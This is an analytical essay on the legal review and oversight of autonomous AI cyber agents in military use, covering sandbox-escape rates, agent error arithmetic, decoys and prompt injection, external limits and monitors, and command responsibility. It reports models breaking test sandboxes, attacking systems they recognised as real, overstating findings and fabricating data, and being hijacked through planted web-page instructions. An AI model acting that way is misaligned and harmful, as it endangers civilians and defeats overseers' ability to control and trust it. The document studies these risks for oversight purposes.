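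Anthropic measures this under more controlled conditions. It places a model in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, after deliberately weakening the seal, and counts how often the model uses credentials or files from outside. Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This large improvement suggests that developers can train for restraint. But at a rate of 3.1 per cent, a unit that ran 30 missions with a similar opening in each would still have about a 61 per cent chance of at least one such violation.

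The figure may also be too favourable. Mythos 5.2's output mentioned a suspicion of being tested more often than that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Other published measures each cover part of the question. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Mythos Preview, reports that monitors found the model circumventing a restriction in fewer than 1 in 10,000 outputs. In coding tests where the evaluators had written the start of the exchange, Mythos Preview took destructive actions 18 to 25 per cent of the time, compared with 40 to 48 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The two results are compatible because the monitors covered everyday work, most of which gives the model no reason to act in these ways.

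OpenAI presents GPT-6 Astra as good at respecting the boundaries of a task. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports independent tests in which the model exceeded its scope, though the article calls for some caution because it appeared on the blog of a company that sells protection against such attacks. In OpenAI's own tests with users who tried to trick the model, it refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This refusal rate does not show whether the model would stay out of a clinic's network when working for an authorised user.

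### What agents get wrong about what they see

An agent can stay inside its limits and still misidentify a machine. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which ten hired professionals and an agent system called ARTEMIS looked for security flaws on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS came second overall. It found nine real flaws, and 82 per cent of its reports were valid.

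The agent reported more false findings than the professionals did. In one case it claimed to have logged in with a default password because the web server had returned a success code, but the server had only sent it back to the login page. Such a mistake wastes a few minutes of a tester's time. If a commander shut down a machine because an agent mistakenly reported that it was the radar server, the wrong computer could be disabled. The trial is a year old and today's models are much stronger, so the 82 per cent should not be taken as current. The trial is still one of the few direct comparisons between agents and people on a live network.

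In September 2025, a group known as GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in real attacks against about 30 organisations, and agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the work (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon et al., 2026). Anthropic, which detected the group, believes the Chinese state sponsors it. That November, Anthropic reported that Claude had frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. Claude claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as important discoveries.

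Mittelsteadt and colleagues think this problem is fading quickly. They point to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers complained in 2025 of many AI-generated reports of bugs that did not exist. By 2026 the maintainers were receiving more reports of confirmed flaws than before AI. This is encouraging, but maintainers can check a bug report by running the code. An agent in an enemy network often has no comparable way to check whether a server runs a radar or a town's water meters, and the water company's staff will not correct its mistakes.

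The GTG-1002 errors also matter after an operation. If an agent may overstate what it did, a commander or legal adviser cannot rely on its account as the record. The unit needs logs from equipment that the agent cannot alter.

### Rare targets

Suppose an agent searches a network of 10,000 machines, of which 20 are military targets. Its target check has 99 per cent sensitivity, meaning that it flags 99 per cent of real targets, and 99 per cent specificity, meaning that it passes over 99 per cent of other machines. The check flags about 20 real targets (0.99 × 20) and about 100 machines that are not targets (0.01 × 9,980), so about five in six of its flags are wrong.

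An engineer could truthfully describe this check as 99 per cent accurate even though five out of six of its alarms would be false. Non-targets outnumber targets by 499 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. A lawyer who sees "99 per cent" in a test report therefore has to ask how many non-targets the agent will examine.

| Search | Real targets flagged | Other machines flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
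|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 machines, 20 targets, 99% specificity | about 20 | about 100 | 83% |
| 10,000 machines, 20 targets, 99.9% specificity | about 20 | about 10 | 34% |
| 200 machines, 20 targets, 99% specificity | about 20 | about 2 | 8% |

Restricting the search to 200 machines helps more than making the check ten times better. Limiting where the agent may look therefore improves its accuracy and contains its mistakes. Stuxnet could search very widely because its check set conditions so specific that hardly any plant other than its target could have met them.

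A second check would reduce the number of wrong targets if its errors were independent of the first's. If each check correctly rejected 99 per cent of wrong machines, about one wrong machine in 10,000 would pass both. But if both checks rely on the same misleading computer name, they will make the same mistake.

### Long missions

Suppose that an agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious error each time it decides something, such as whether to log in to a machine or run a command. The chance that it makes 500 decisions in a row without a serious error is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 0.61. It therefore has about a 39 per cent chance of making at least one serious error in a mission of 500 decisions.

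To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the agent would need an error rate of about 1 in 50,000 per decision. If a unit then ran 50 such missions, the chance that at least one went wrong would again be about 39 per cent. A low error rate is therefore less reassuring at the scale that makes agents attractive. A force that attacks 30 organisations at once, as GTG-1002 did, makes many more decisions in a month than a team of people could.

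The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and the July incidents suggest that they often are not. Once Mythos 5 had concluded that it was in a simulation, it never revisited that conclusion and interpreted later evidence to fit it. It even took the automated scanners that installed its package for part of the exercise. At the same average error rate, clustered errors affect fewer missions, but each affected mission has more of them. A commander might accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of one wrong login more easily than a one-in-a-thousand chance of fifty wrong logins.

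### Small tests

An agent that sometimes goes out of scope can still pass a long series of tests. If it goes out of scope in 1 run out of 1,000 on average, the chance of 3,000 clean, independent runs is about 5 per cent (0.999^3,000). A reviewer who wants 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 independent runs with no failures, or about 4,700 if one fails.

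Zero Energy included 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. If all 12 had also been free of out-of-scope actions, that would show with the same confidence only that the failure rate was below about 22 per cent. At the median cost of $168 per run, 3,000 runs would cost about half a million dollars and take about 46,000 hours, or 19 days with 100 copies running at once. A defence ministry could afford this for an important agent, though probably not after every small change to its instructions.

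The runs also have to be independent. Running the agent 3,000 times on one simulated network provides a lot of evidence about its reliability on that network but much less about others. A better test would use many networks that differ in layout, naming and mix of civilian and military machines, and would report results for each network separately.

### False signals

All three calculations assume that errors happen by chance, but an enemy can cause them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues recommend agent honeypots, decoy systems designed to attract autonomous attackers and show defenders how those attackers work. If the defenders of the 10,000-machine network added 500 decoys that fooled the agent's check nine times in ten, the agent would flag about 570 machines, of which only about 20 would be real targets. Its specificity would still be 99 per cent on undisguised machines like those the engineers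 used to measure it.

Disabling an empty decoy does little harm to civilians, although it reveals the attacker's methods. A false label on a real civilian machine is more dangerous. A tired administrator could mislabel a machine by accident, or an enemy who learned which clues an agent relies on could do so deliberately and then publicise the harm.

An enemy can also redirect an agent by putting instructions in a file or on a web page, because a language model receives its orders and the text it finds in the same form. In September 2026 a researcher hijacked Claude Code by asking it to summarise a web page, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. A defender could leave such instructions where an intruder would look first, such as in a file named "passwords". The defender might instruct the agent to report success and stop, which would merely waste the attacker's time,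 or direct it to another network.

The arithmetic for long missions and small tests fails when someone deliberately tries to trick the agent. If one planted file works against an agent, it will probably work against every copy of that agent, so errors across 50 missions are no longer independent. Similarly, 3,000 test runs without an error don't measure how the agent responds to a trick that appeared in none of them. Human hackers also fall for decoys, but a team usually has several people who may disagree, and a person who has been fooled can warn the others.

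Defenders or a third party could also make a civilian network look like a training range, which might lead an agent to treat it with less care. The models in the July incidents did things they might otherwise have avoided because their instructions said that nothing was real. No public case of such a deception appears to exist, but evidence as weak as a date led Mythos 5 to conclude that it was in a test.

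### Limits outside the agent

Anthropic's documentation for its commercial *Web fetch tool* describes technical limits on what an agent can do. With this tool, Claude can open only addresses that the user has supplied or that earlier searches and fetches have returned. The operator can also restrict it to a list of approved domains and cap the number of requests. Anthropic warns that some risk remains.

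The link-shortening case shows that such a limit can fail when an approved address forwards traffic, because the agent can then reach any place it can forward to. An engineer who draws up an address list for the radar operation would have to check every machine on it for forwarding, including mail servers and remote-access gateways, which exist to pass traffic on.

| Limit | How it can fail | Use in an enemy's network |
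|---|---|---|
| A filter that allows only listed addresses | Someone misconfigures it, or a listed machine forwards traffic elsewhere | Covers only traffic that passes through the attacker's equipment |
| Credentials for a few accounts only | The agent finds more passwords on the machines it enters | Weak, because finding passwords is part of the job |
| No destructive tools | The agent writes a script or uses the target's own commands | Partial |
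| A person approves each destructive step | The person relies on the agent's mistaken description of the machine | Works while the connection lasts |
| A monitor that blocks forbidden commands | It misses some and wrongly stops others | Works if commands pass through the attacker's side |

Anthropic now uses a monitor that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The monitor blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In evaluations inside its own sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no example of a model breaking the sandbox boundary to reach something outside. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

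This is the best public evidence that external limits work. It comes from a company that, like a force defending its own network, controls all the computers involved. An attacker whose model runs on its own computers can still monitor each outgoing command. But Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect AI malware that works inside a victim's network with little or no contact with its operators. The attacker's filter, monitor and approver could not then check the malware's commands.

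External limits also have to withstand the agent. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment by finding a previously unknown flaw in it. An agent could also attack a filter that runs as software on a machine it can reach, and the better the agent is at hacking, the less protection such a filter gives. The safest arrangement is to put the filter on separate equipment for which the agent has no credentials, and to have someone try to get through it before the agent does. In the July incidents, nobody had verified that the internet connection was closed, and a simple check would have shown that it was open.

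An agent's own judgement is most useful for preventing harm that nobody anticipated, such as when a permitted machine has an unknown civilian use. A filter only examines addresses, so one that permits the radar server will let the agent shut it down even if an ambulance program is running there. The agent might notice the program and stop. However, the evidence from 2026 does not justify relying on judgement where a hard limit is available. In four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems were real and went on attacking them.

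A reviewer could therefore treat the external limits as the main safeguard and rely on the agent's judgement only as far as tests support it. On that basis, there is a strong case for approving a defensive agent that runs behind a verified filter on its owner's network. The case is weaker for an agent that must find its way to the radar server through machines nobody has listed, because it depends largely on its own judgement, and published error rates for that are still one percent or more.

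### The data that would settle it

The most useful figure would be how often an agent goes out of scope when it has both the opportunity and a reason to. AISI could begin to measure this by adding machines to Zero Energy, putting them off limits in the instructions, making one of them the easiest route to the goal, and counting how often a model enters it. The test should also compare clear limits with vague ones, because an agent's instructions in the July incidents set no limits on where to search. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had explained which systems were in scope.

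Human teams should carry out the same orders on the same networks as the agents. Lin and colleagues ran such a comparison on a live network, but they were looking for security flaws and did not measure civilian harm. A military version would count entries into protected machines, wrong targets disabled and mistakes the operator noticed in time.

A separate team that knows how the agent works should then try to deceive it, for example by changing names, planting files or disguising civilian computers. The test report should give the worst result as well as the average, because an enemy will repeat whatever works. The testers should use the exact configuration that the unit will deploy, with the same safeguards turned off, and should hide signs of the test from the agent as far as they can.

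If a current agent made fewer serious errors than trained teams over several thousand varied runs, and this remained largely true when an adversary tried to deceive it, refusing to approve it would be hard to justify, even for some offensive uses. If its error rate stayed low on ordinary networks but rose to 10 or 20 per cent against a skilled deceiver, a reviewer would have good reason to approve it only where the defender controls the environment. Armed forces may already have such figures, but they have not published them.

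## Who can approve decisions made at machine speed

A reviewer who cannot rely on an agent's judgement can still clear the agent on condition that a person makes the hard decisions. Operational approval would then settle the questions that the weapons review leaves open. This works only if the person can decide in time. An agent may enter a machine and shut it down before its operator has read its last message.

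### What planners and commanders must do

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I lists the precautions that "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must take. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, refrain if that harm would be excessive, and cancel or suspend the attack if the facts change. The planners of the radar operation could meet some of these duties days in advance, but others come up only while the agent is working:

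| Duty | Before launch | During the operation, by a person | Only by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the target | Check the radar server against intelligence | Check any machine the agent asks about | Check machines it disables without asking |
| Choose means that limit harm | Select its tools, hours and permitted actions | Order a milder action | Pick the commands and scripts it uses on the way |
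| Refrain if harm would be excessive | Weigh the server's known civilian uses | Weigh uses the agent reports | Weigh uses it finds but does not report |
| Cancel or suspend | Recheck the facts just before launch | Stop the agent while the connection lasts | Stop by itself after losing contact |

The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest to apply. It makes more sense to treat an agent's attack as beginning when the agent acts on the server than when its operators start it, so the duty to cancel would last through all the hours before the agent acts. One could argue that an agent can't be recalled once started, like a shell in flight, which nobody can call back and the law does not require anyone to. But a shell lands within minutes, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest range took about 15 hours.

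Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in every military operation, including those that are not attacks. The Tallinn Manual interprets this as a duty to stay aware of the situation throughout an operation. Under that interpretation, approval before launch is not enough, because a person or system has to keep checking while the operation runs.

### Whether a person has to decide

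In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen (2020) goes through Article 57 clause by clause and finds nothing that requires human judgement. He argues that the article prescribes an analysis, which a machine may carry out if it does so well enough. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of following the law but should not be "an end in itself". The ICRC holds instead that the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks must make these judgements.

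Jensen uses an example from Merel Ekelhof, who writes on military targeting, to show that control is already spread among many people. A pilot on a bombing mission in bad weather cannot see the target and relies on the staff who approved it, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system. Such attacks are routine. The comparison works for an agent sent to one named server, because staff can check the server much as they would check a building. It is weaker for the machines on the way, because nobody has checked in advance the ones the agent discovers during the operation.

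Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, also wants states to be able to use agents, because an intrusion can do its damage in seconds. But he thinks agents judge context poorly. He cites a medical model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care, and the model learned from their good recoveries without accounting for the treatment. A network agent could similarly learn that shutting down dispatch computers does little harm, if every dispatch room in its training data had a backup.

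He proposes four precautions:

- **Reconnaissance:** The state maps its adversary's networks before any crisis. Margulies would make spying a duty where it is feasible, because an agent without such a map is "flying blind".
- **Coordination:** A second system, trained differently, checks the first. He points to the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which software acted on a single faulty sensor.
- **Repairs:** If the agent damages a third party's systems, the state supplies a software fix where it can.
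- **Review:** People outside the chain of command, including civilian engineers, examine how the agent performed.

He admits that much of this goes beyond current law, and that repairs are the least practicable of the four.

Margulies applies the same precautions in peacetime, when a state may answer another state's violation with a proportionate countermeasure. An arbitral tribunal accepted in a 1978 dispute over air routes between France and the United States that such proportionality "can at best be accomplished by approximation". Margulies infers that a state whose agent strikes back deserves some leeway if the state took the precautions. If the state could not map the network and had no good reason to expect the agent to be precise, using it anyway would be evidence of a violation.

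Jensen and Margulies disagree most about how much a weapons review can do. Jensen's conclusion depends on a "rigorous weapons review" that keeps examining whatever the system learns. Margulies argues that Article 36 sets a low threshold, since a weapon passes if some use of it would be lawful. If he is right, passing an ordinary review does not give Jensen the assurance he needs, and only something like Copeland's functional review would. The incidents of July 2026 support Margulies, because a review that tested only for some lawful use could have cleared models that kept attacking systems after identifying them as real.

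### When the commander answers for the agent

Approval also affects whom a court could punish. A commander commits a war crime directly if they intend an agent to attack civilians or know that it will, but not if they send it to attack a radar server and it accidentally disables a clinic. Recklessness is not enough for the International Criminal Court to convict.

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, propose treating an autonomous weapon as a subordinate under the doctrine of command responsibility, which holds commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. The doctrine has three main conditions: the commander had effective control over the subordinate, knew or should have known about the crime, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures.

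*Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Justice in Conflict, 2025) notes that international criminal law has largely assumed human offenders capable of intent, which suggests that software cannot commit a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a harmful act is enough for a commander to be liable for not stopping it. For example, if a mentally impaired soldier kills civilians, his commander can be liable even though the soldier is not guilty. But an agent that picks the wrong server may be more like a soldier who makes an honest mistake, which is normally not a crime. No court appears to have adopted Buchan and Tsagourias's argument.

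Their account is still a useful guide to what a careful commander would do. She has effective control if the agent is limited to certain targets, networks and times, and she can monitor and stop it. She may lose control if it decides too fast, sends back more data than anyone can read, or enters a network cut off from the outside. An agent that carries out an order in an unexpected way is still under her command, and only one that pursues a goal of its own is outside it. By that test, the models that attacked real companies while trying to finish an exercise were still under command.

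A commander who launches an agent cannot plead ignorance of the technology. If the agent mistook a civilian network for a military one in training, or a security company reported a defect in it, she should have known that it might fail that way again. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that nobody can foresee everything a highly autonomous weapon will do, but add that a reasonable commander would not deploy one that she cannot control, cannot reliably predict or has not tested. The agent's speed might excuse her for failing to stop it, but it would not excuse her for launching it.

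Margulies imagines a state planting autonomous malware in a rival's networks in advance, so that it can identify an attacker and respond at once. This conflicts in practice with Buchan and Tsagourias, who hold that the duty to control a weapon is continuous. For them, a new commander who learns of a predecessor's dormant code, and knows it will cause a crime, must try to prevent its activation. On this view, an agent that waited in a foreign network for two years would need somebody to supervise it throughout.

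Buchan and Tsagourias say that command responsibility does not reach developers or the officials who authorise a weapon for military use. Jensen thinks the duty to take precautions extends to people in research, production, review and approval, which leaves "no accountability gap". Both views can be right, since Jensen is describing a duty and Buchan and Tsagourias are describing criminal liability. The commander therefore carries the greatest criminal risk for an agent that other people tested and cleared, so she has a strong reason to ask what their tests covered.

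### Three ways to approve

**A person approves each destructive step.** This suits an operation with one or two destructive steps, such as stopping the radar program. When there are many, approval becomes hurried. In *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026), Lieutenant General Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. If checking the work took a tenth as long as doing it, the officer would need about 13 working days to check those two days of output. People also tend to trust a machine that is usually right, and after a hundred sound requests an approver may barely read the next one.

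The approver also never sees a step that the agent doesn't classify as destructive, such as guessing passwords until a clinic's computer locks everyone out.

**A person watches and can stop the agent.** This design copes better with speed because the agent does not have to wait, but the watcher is always behind. If the agent acts every two seconds and she needs half a minute to notice a mistake and press stop, the agent will take 15 more actions. Orderly reports can also falsely reassure her. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that AI can create an "illusion of precision and control".

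The design fails if the agent loses contact. Stuxnet's operators could not reach it inside Natanz because the plant's network had no connection to the internet. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that a commander in that position may have to warn the enemy that a weapon is loose in its network. Few commanders would want to, since the warning would expose the operation. Engineers could instead build a timer outside the model that shuts the agent down after five minutes without a signal. That would protect civilians when a connection drops, but it would also end any mission in an isolated network within minutes.

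**A person approves a bounded mission in advance.** The agent then works within those bounds without a connection or further approval. The approval is only as reliable as the intelligence it was based on, which can go out of date. Suppose the commander approves a list of ten military computers, and each has a 1 in 500 chance per day of acquiring a civilian use. The chance that at least one has done so is 2 per cent after a day and about 45 per cent after 30 days. Planners can reduce this risk by giving the approval an expiry date and checking the list again just before launch.

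Advance approval is most convincing for defending one's own network, because the owner can keep an up-to-date record of what each machine does. Margulies extends it to responses abroad. He argues that a state may test beforehand whether its passive defences and milder options would stop a large attack, instead of waiting until the attack has begun. Otherwise, he says, the victim might lose the ability to respond at all.

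### What Army Cyber Command says

The US Army practised for this problem in April 2026 in a tabletop exercise with executives from 14 technology companies, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. In the scenario, set in 2027, an adversary in the Indo-Pacific used AI to launch "salvo after salvo" of attacks that adapted to the Army's defences, arguably too fast for people to keep up. The participants discussed their suggestions instead of simulating each move. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* reports that the exercise concerned only defence.

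Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, asked afterwards whether the amount of human involvement should depend on the situation, since there might be "a different risk appetite" in conflict than in peacetime. Eubank told his staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum" for agents. The idea has some legal support, because a check that is feasible on a quiet day may not be feasible under heavy attack. But Article 57 applies in armed conflict, so the Army cannot justify taking less care with civilian networks by accepting more risk to its own.

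US Cyber Command, which covers all the services, took a firmer position that month. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) quotes an official named Novotny as saying that it "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". He also said that if the command trained a model to hack an entire country, it would know in advance about the hospitals and schools. Approving a bounded mission relies on the same assumption, which is too optimistic because a planner can know where every hospital is without knowing which servers it depends on.

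By August, Eubank's position was that "humans are all responsible for risk", and he said that the command had not let any agents assume it, though his qualification "right now, today" suggested that this might change. In DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents*, he described daily meetings to set the agents' limits and decide whether a person or an agent should answer for each risk.

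According to Ceder, he said in October that all work was still "human-in-the-loop". People watch agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides whether an agent may do a task unsupervised. That decision would amount to approval in advance. The evidence the board requires does not appear to be public. The same month, Biddle (2026) reported in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* on documents showing that the military was trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack adversaries.

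Eubank's statement that people hold all the risk does not show which of the three designs the command uses, because people can be responsible under any of them. The October description is also ambiguous. Ceder reports that each team of agents checked in with its human team daily. If that was the main contact, the people were supervising from a distance and not approving each step, since an agent can take thousands of actions between daily check-ins.

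### Evidence for advance approval

A board choosing between these designs needs evidence about the approvers as well as the agents. Engineers could run the same agent on the same simulated networks under all three designs, with approvers working at the pace of a real operation. They would plant mistaken requests among the sound ones and count how many the approvers stopped.

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests would disable the wrong machine. If approvers stop 18 of them, only 2 errors remain, and giving up live approval would be hard to defend. If tired approvers stop only 4, leaving 16 errors, live approval adds little, and a bounded mission with strong technical limits might be safer.

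The tests should also change the facts after someone has signed the approval. For example, engineers could move an ambulance dispatch program onto the radar server an hour before launch, then cut contact with the agent once it is inside. The important result is how often the agent finds the program and leaves the server running. After both tests and real operations, reviewers outside the chain of command should compare the approval with logs that the agent could not alter.

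Approval in advance would be good enough for a class of missions if the agent caused no more civilian harm under it than under live approval, even when the facts had changed since the approval. A force could probably show this first for agents that guard its own network, where it can restore any machine that an agent shuts down by mistake.

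## An offensive and a defensive agent taken through a review

The US Army is developing both offensive and defensive agents. ECHOTRIBBLE, a project of Army Cyber Command, would send agents through an adversary's network to "neutralize" targets. Project Griffin and Task Force Lexington use agents against intruders in the Army's own network.

The US Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019) applies to any weapon that the Army intends to develop, buy or field, including cyber weapons and off-the-shelf purchases. No legal review of these programmes appears to be public, though the Army may have conducted some in secret. An outsider lacks the technical descriptions and test data that an Army lawyer would have, and so can only illustrate how a review might go.

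### ECHOTRIBBLE in public and in leaked documents

The project's official name is the Agentic C2 Framework Tool, according to *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (Markovic, 2026). The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), a defence nonprofit in Augusta, Georgia, is developing the tool with Army Cyber Command and the command's technology centre.

*US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes what CFIC has published. CFIC held an event for possible suppliers on 24 June, which 43 people from 29 organisations attended. Companies later submitted 65 white papers, five gave presentations, and the assessors picked one bid on 8 October. CFIC has not named the winner, but said a statement of work and a contract would follow.

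According to Stanciuc, CFIC also published the main requirements. The agent should need only "minimal human oversight", even in cloud systems and air-gapped ones, which have no connection to other networks. In one example in the June slides, the agent starts on a single laptop, searches the local network and builds a tailored version of itself for each of three other devices: an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC.

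According to the slides, the prototype was due around 23 November, roughly six months after work began. But CFIC picked the bid only in October, so a company that still needed six months would deliver no earlier than April 2027. No news of a signed contract or a working prototype seems to have appeared by early December.

Biddle, who obtained the leaked documents, reports that the project is "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Neutralising a target could mean deleting a threat or disabling it "completely or temporarily". According to Markovic's summary of Biddle's article, the agents would report back as little as possible, hide any messages they had to send, and destroy themselves afterwards. Operators could preset triggers that determine what the agents attack and where.

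Biddle asked Army Cyber Command how it would prevent accidental damage and got no reply. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) includes warnings from experts Biddle interviewed. Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, asked whether an agent might take down an American water utility because the enemy had set up its command system there. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation said that current public AI lacks the knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea.

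### The Army's defensive agents

Project Griffin is a pilot for agents that read data from the Army's network sensors and respond to attacks. In October the Army awarded Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology a total of $2.6 million for the project, according to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026).

DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* describes the Army's request for agents that would act through security products it already uses, such as Microsoft Defender. They would have seven functions, ranging from temporary firewall blocks to fixing software flaws. Administrators would set how confident an agent must be before it takes a given response. The Army also wants an "undo" function, a complete record of every action, and a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions at higher levels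 of response within seconds.

The finished product may not meet all of these requirements. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, wants the agents to respond together with a human operator, or "perhaps in the future even autonomously". He acknowledged that this raises policy and legal questions, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*.

Task Force Lexington's agents practise in a sandbox and then hunt for intruders in the Army's part of the Defence Department's network. In DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), Lieutenant General Eubank said that none of them "have strayed to this point" and that the command would "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

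### The answers side by side

| Question | ECHOTRIBBLE | Griffin and Lexington, inside the Army's network |
|---|---|---|
| Is it reviewable? | Yes, as a weapon | Probably not as a weapon, but a legal check is still worthwhile |
| What is its normal use? | Cross an adversary's network, make copies, disable a target, erase itself | Find an intruder, then block or remove it |
| Can the Army aim it? | Only as well as its triggers identify military systems | Yes, if the Army's list of its own machines is accurate |
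| Can the Army limit its effects? | Doubtful without contact | Largely, if the agent has few functions and the Army can undo them |
| What conditions would make use lawful? | Named military targets, approved copies only, a fixed total of copies, an expiry time, a surviving record | Protection for critical machines, a cap on shutdowns, human approval of irreversible steps, no action outside the network |
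| What tests would show that they hold? | Civilian lookalikes, lost contact, devices that leave the network | False alarms, attempts to trick the agent, timed recovery |
| What would force a new review? | A new model, tool, trigger or type of device | A new model, a looser limit, another network, or any action outside |

### Reviewing ECHOTRIBBLE

A tool that the Army wants mainly for disabling or deleting enemy systems should count as a weapon. A lawyer who thinks an attack requires physical damage could object, but the Army's word "neutralize" weakens the objection. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, which defines military objectives, refers to an object's "total or partial destruction, capture or neutralization". Lawyers who read "attack" broadly infer from this that a force can attack something without physically damaging it. The United States has not joined the Protocol, so an American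 reviewer may find this argument persuasive but is not bound by it.

Other services might have to review the tool too. Stanciuc lists an Air Force cyber squadron among those at the June event. A 2011 US Air Force instruction required legal reviews of cyber capabilities intended for cyberspace operations and allowed no waivers. FAS's *Offensive Cyber Tools to Get Legal Review, Air Force Says* reports that the policy covered even the most highly classified tools.

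The reviewer would then need to know ECHOTRIBBLE's normal use, including whether its target is a military server, a program on that server, or any device that an enemy officer carries. American reviewers look at the proposed concept of employment, according to the Lieber Institute article by McKee and Colclough, and that document should identify the target. ECHOTRIBBLE would copy itself in normal use, so the reviewer could not dismiss damage by a stray copy as misuse.

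Whether the Army can aim the tool depends mostly on the triggers. Stuxnet checked for an unusual set of industrial equipment, but the slides describe an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC, which civilians use everywhere. A trigger that accepted any computer exchanging messages with an air-defence post would also accept the computer of the post's caterer. Locking the damaging code to the intended server, as was done with the Gauss payload, would be safer. The lock would help only if the agent had no other way to do damage, and an agent that can type commands on a computer usually has another way.

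Precise triggers also require the unit to know its target in advance. The slides describe software that finds potential targets by itself, which suggests the Army wants more freedom than such triggers would allow. The reviewer could let the agent search for machines but require a person to confirm any target the unit had not named. The agent then could not attack newly found targets in an air-gapped network, where it would have no way to ask for confirmation.

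Limiting the effects is harder still. CFIC wants the tool to stay lightweight, and its model could run either on the Army's computers or on the captured device. If it runs on the Army's computers, the Army can check commands there, but every step needs a connection, which is impossible in an air-gapped network and hard to reconcile with reporting back as little as possible. If it runs on the captured device, it has to be small enough for a laptop or an iPad, and the Army cannot stop it from outside. Test results for large commercial models would then be a poor guide, because a smaller model will probably make more mistakes.

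The number of copies also needs a limit. If every copy made three more, five rounds would produce 363 copies. Engineers could prevent this without any contact by giving the first agent an allowance of 20 copies to share among its descendants. An agent that received an allowance of five could make at most five more copies, including those its own copies made. The total could never exceed 20, as long as ordinary code kept the count and the model could not change it.

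Each copy raises a second problem, because the lawyer reviewed the version on the laptop but not the one the agent writes for the iPad. The Army could test a version for each permitted device beforehand and let the agent choose among them. The agent would have to leave any unfamiliar device alone. This would make it less flexible, but otherwise the review would cover only the first machine it entered.

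An air gap does not reliably contain an agent either. Whatever carries the agent into an isolated network, such as a contractor's laptop, can also carry a copy out. A device holding a copy might be switched off when the other copies erase themselves, then restart months later on the contractor's home network. The agent's expiry time would need to work whenever the device restarts, even if its clock is wrong.

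Self-deletion removes code that could do harm later, but it also destroys evidence of what the agent did. If a clinic's computer failed during the operation, a legal adviser would want to know whether the agent had touched it. The unit could require the agent to send a short encrypted record before erasing itself. An agent in an air-gapped network could not send one, so the unit might never know. This is a good reason to limit the agent's use in air-gapped networks to those with no civilian users.

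An American lawyer who asked only the three standard questions might still clear ECHOTRIBBLE. Nothing public suggests that it would cause unnecessary suffering or that it belongs to a prohibited class. Its triggers would also help it pass the test for inherently indiscriminate weapons, as target checks did for the fictional malware in Scenario 10. But a working kill switch strengthened the case for that malware, and an agent with almost no contact may not have one. Under Copeland's functional review, the lawyer would also assess how well the agent identifies targets and spares other machines.

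Based on the public facts, a careful reviewer should refuse general clearance and consider a much narrower use in an armed conflict, against named systems in networks that only enemy forces use. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point support this caution in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, where they consider the technical robustness and governance needed for responsible use underdeveloped.

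The statement of work is the best place to set these conditions, because the company can still design for them. It could also require the company to pay for enough tests. If engineers tested three types of device on ten networks, with and without contact, and ran each of the 60 combinations 300 times, they would need 18,000 runs. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Britain's hardest cyber range cost $168. At that price, the tests would cost about $3 million, more than both Griffin awards together. A smaller model would be cheaper to run, but the builders would still have to make ten realistic networks.

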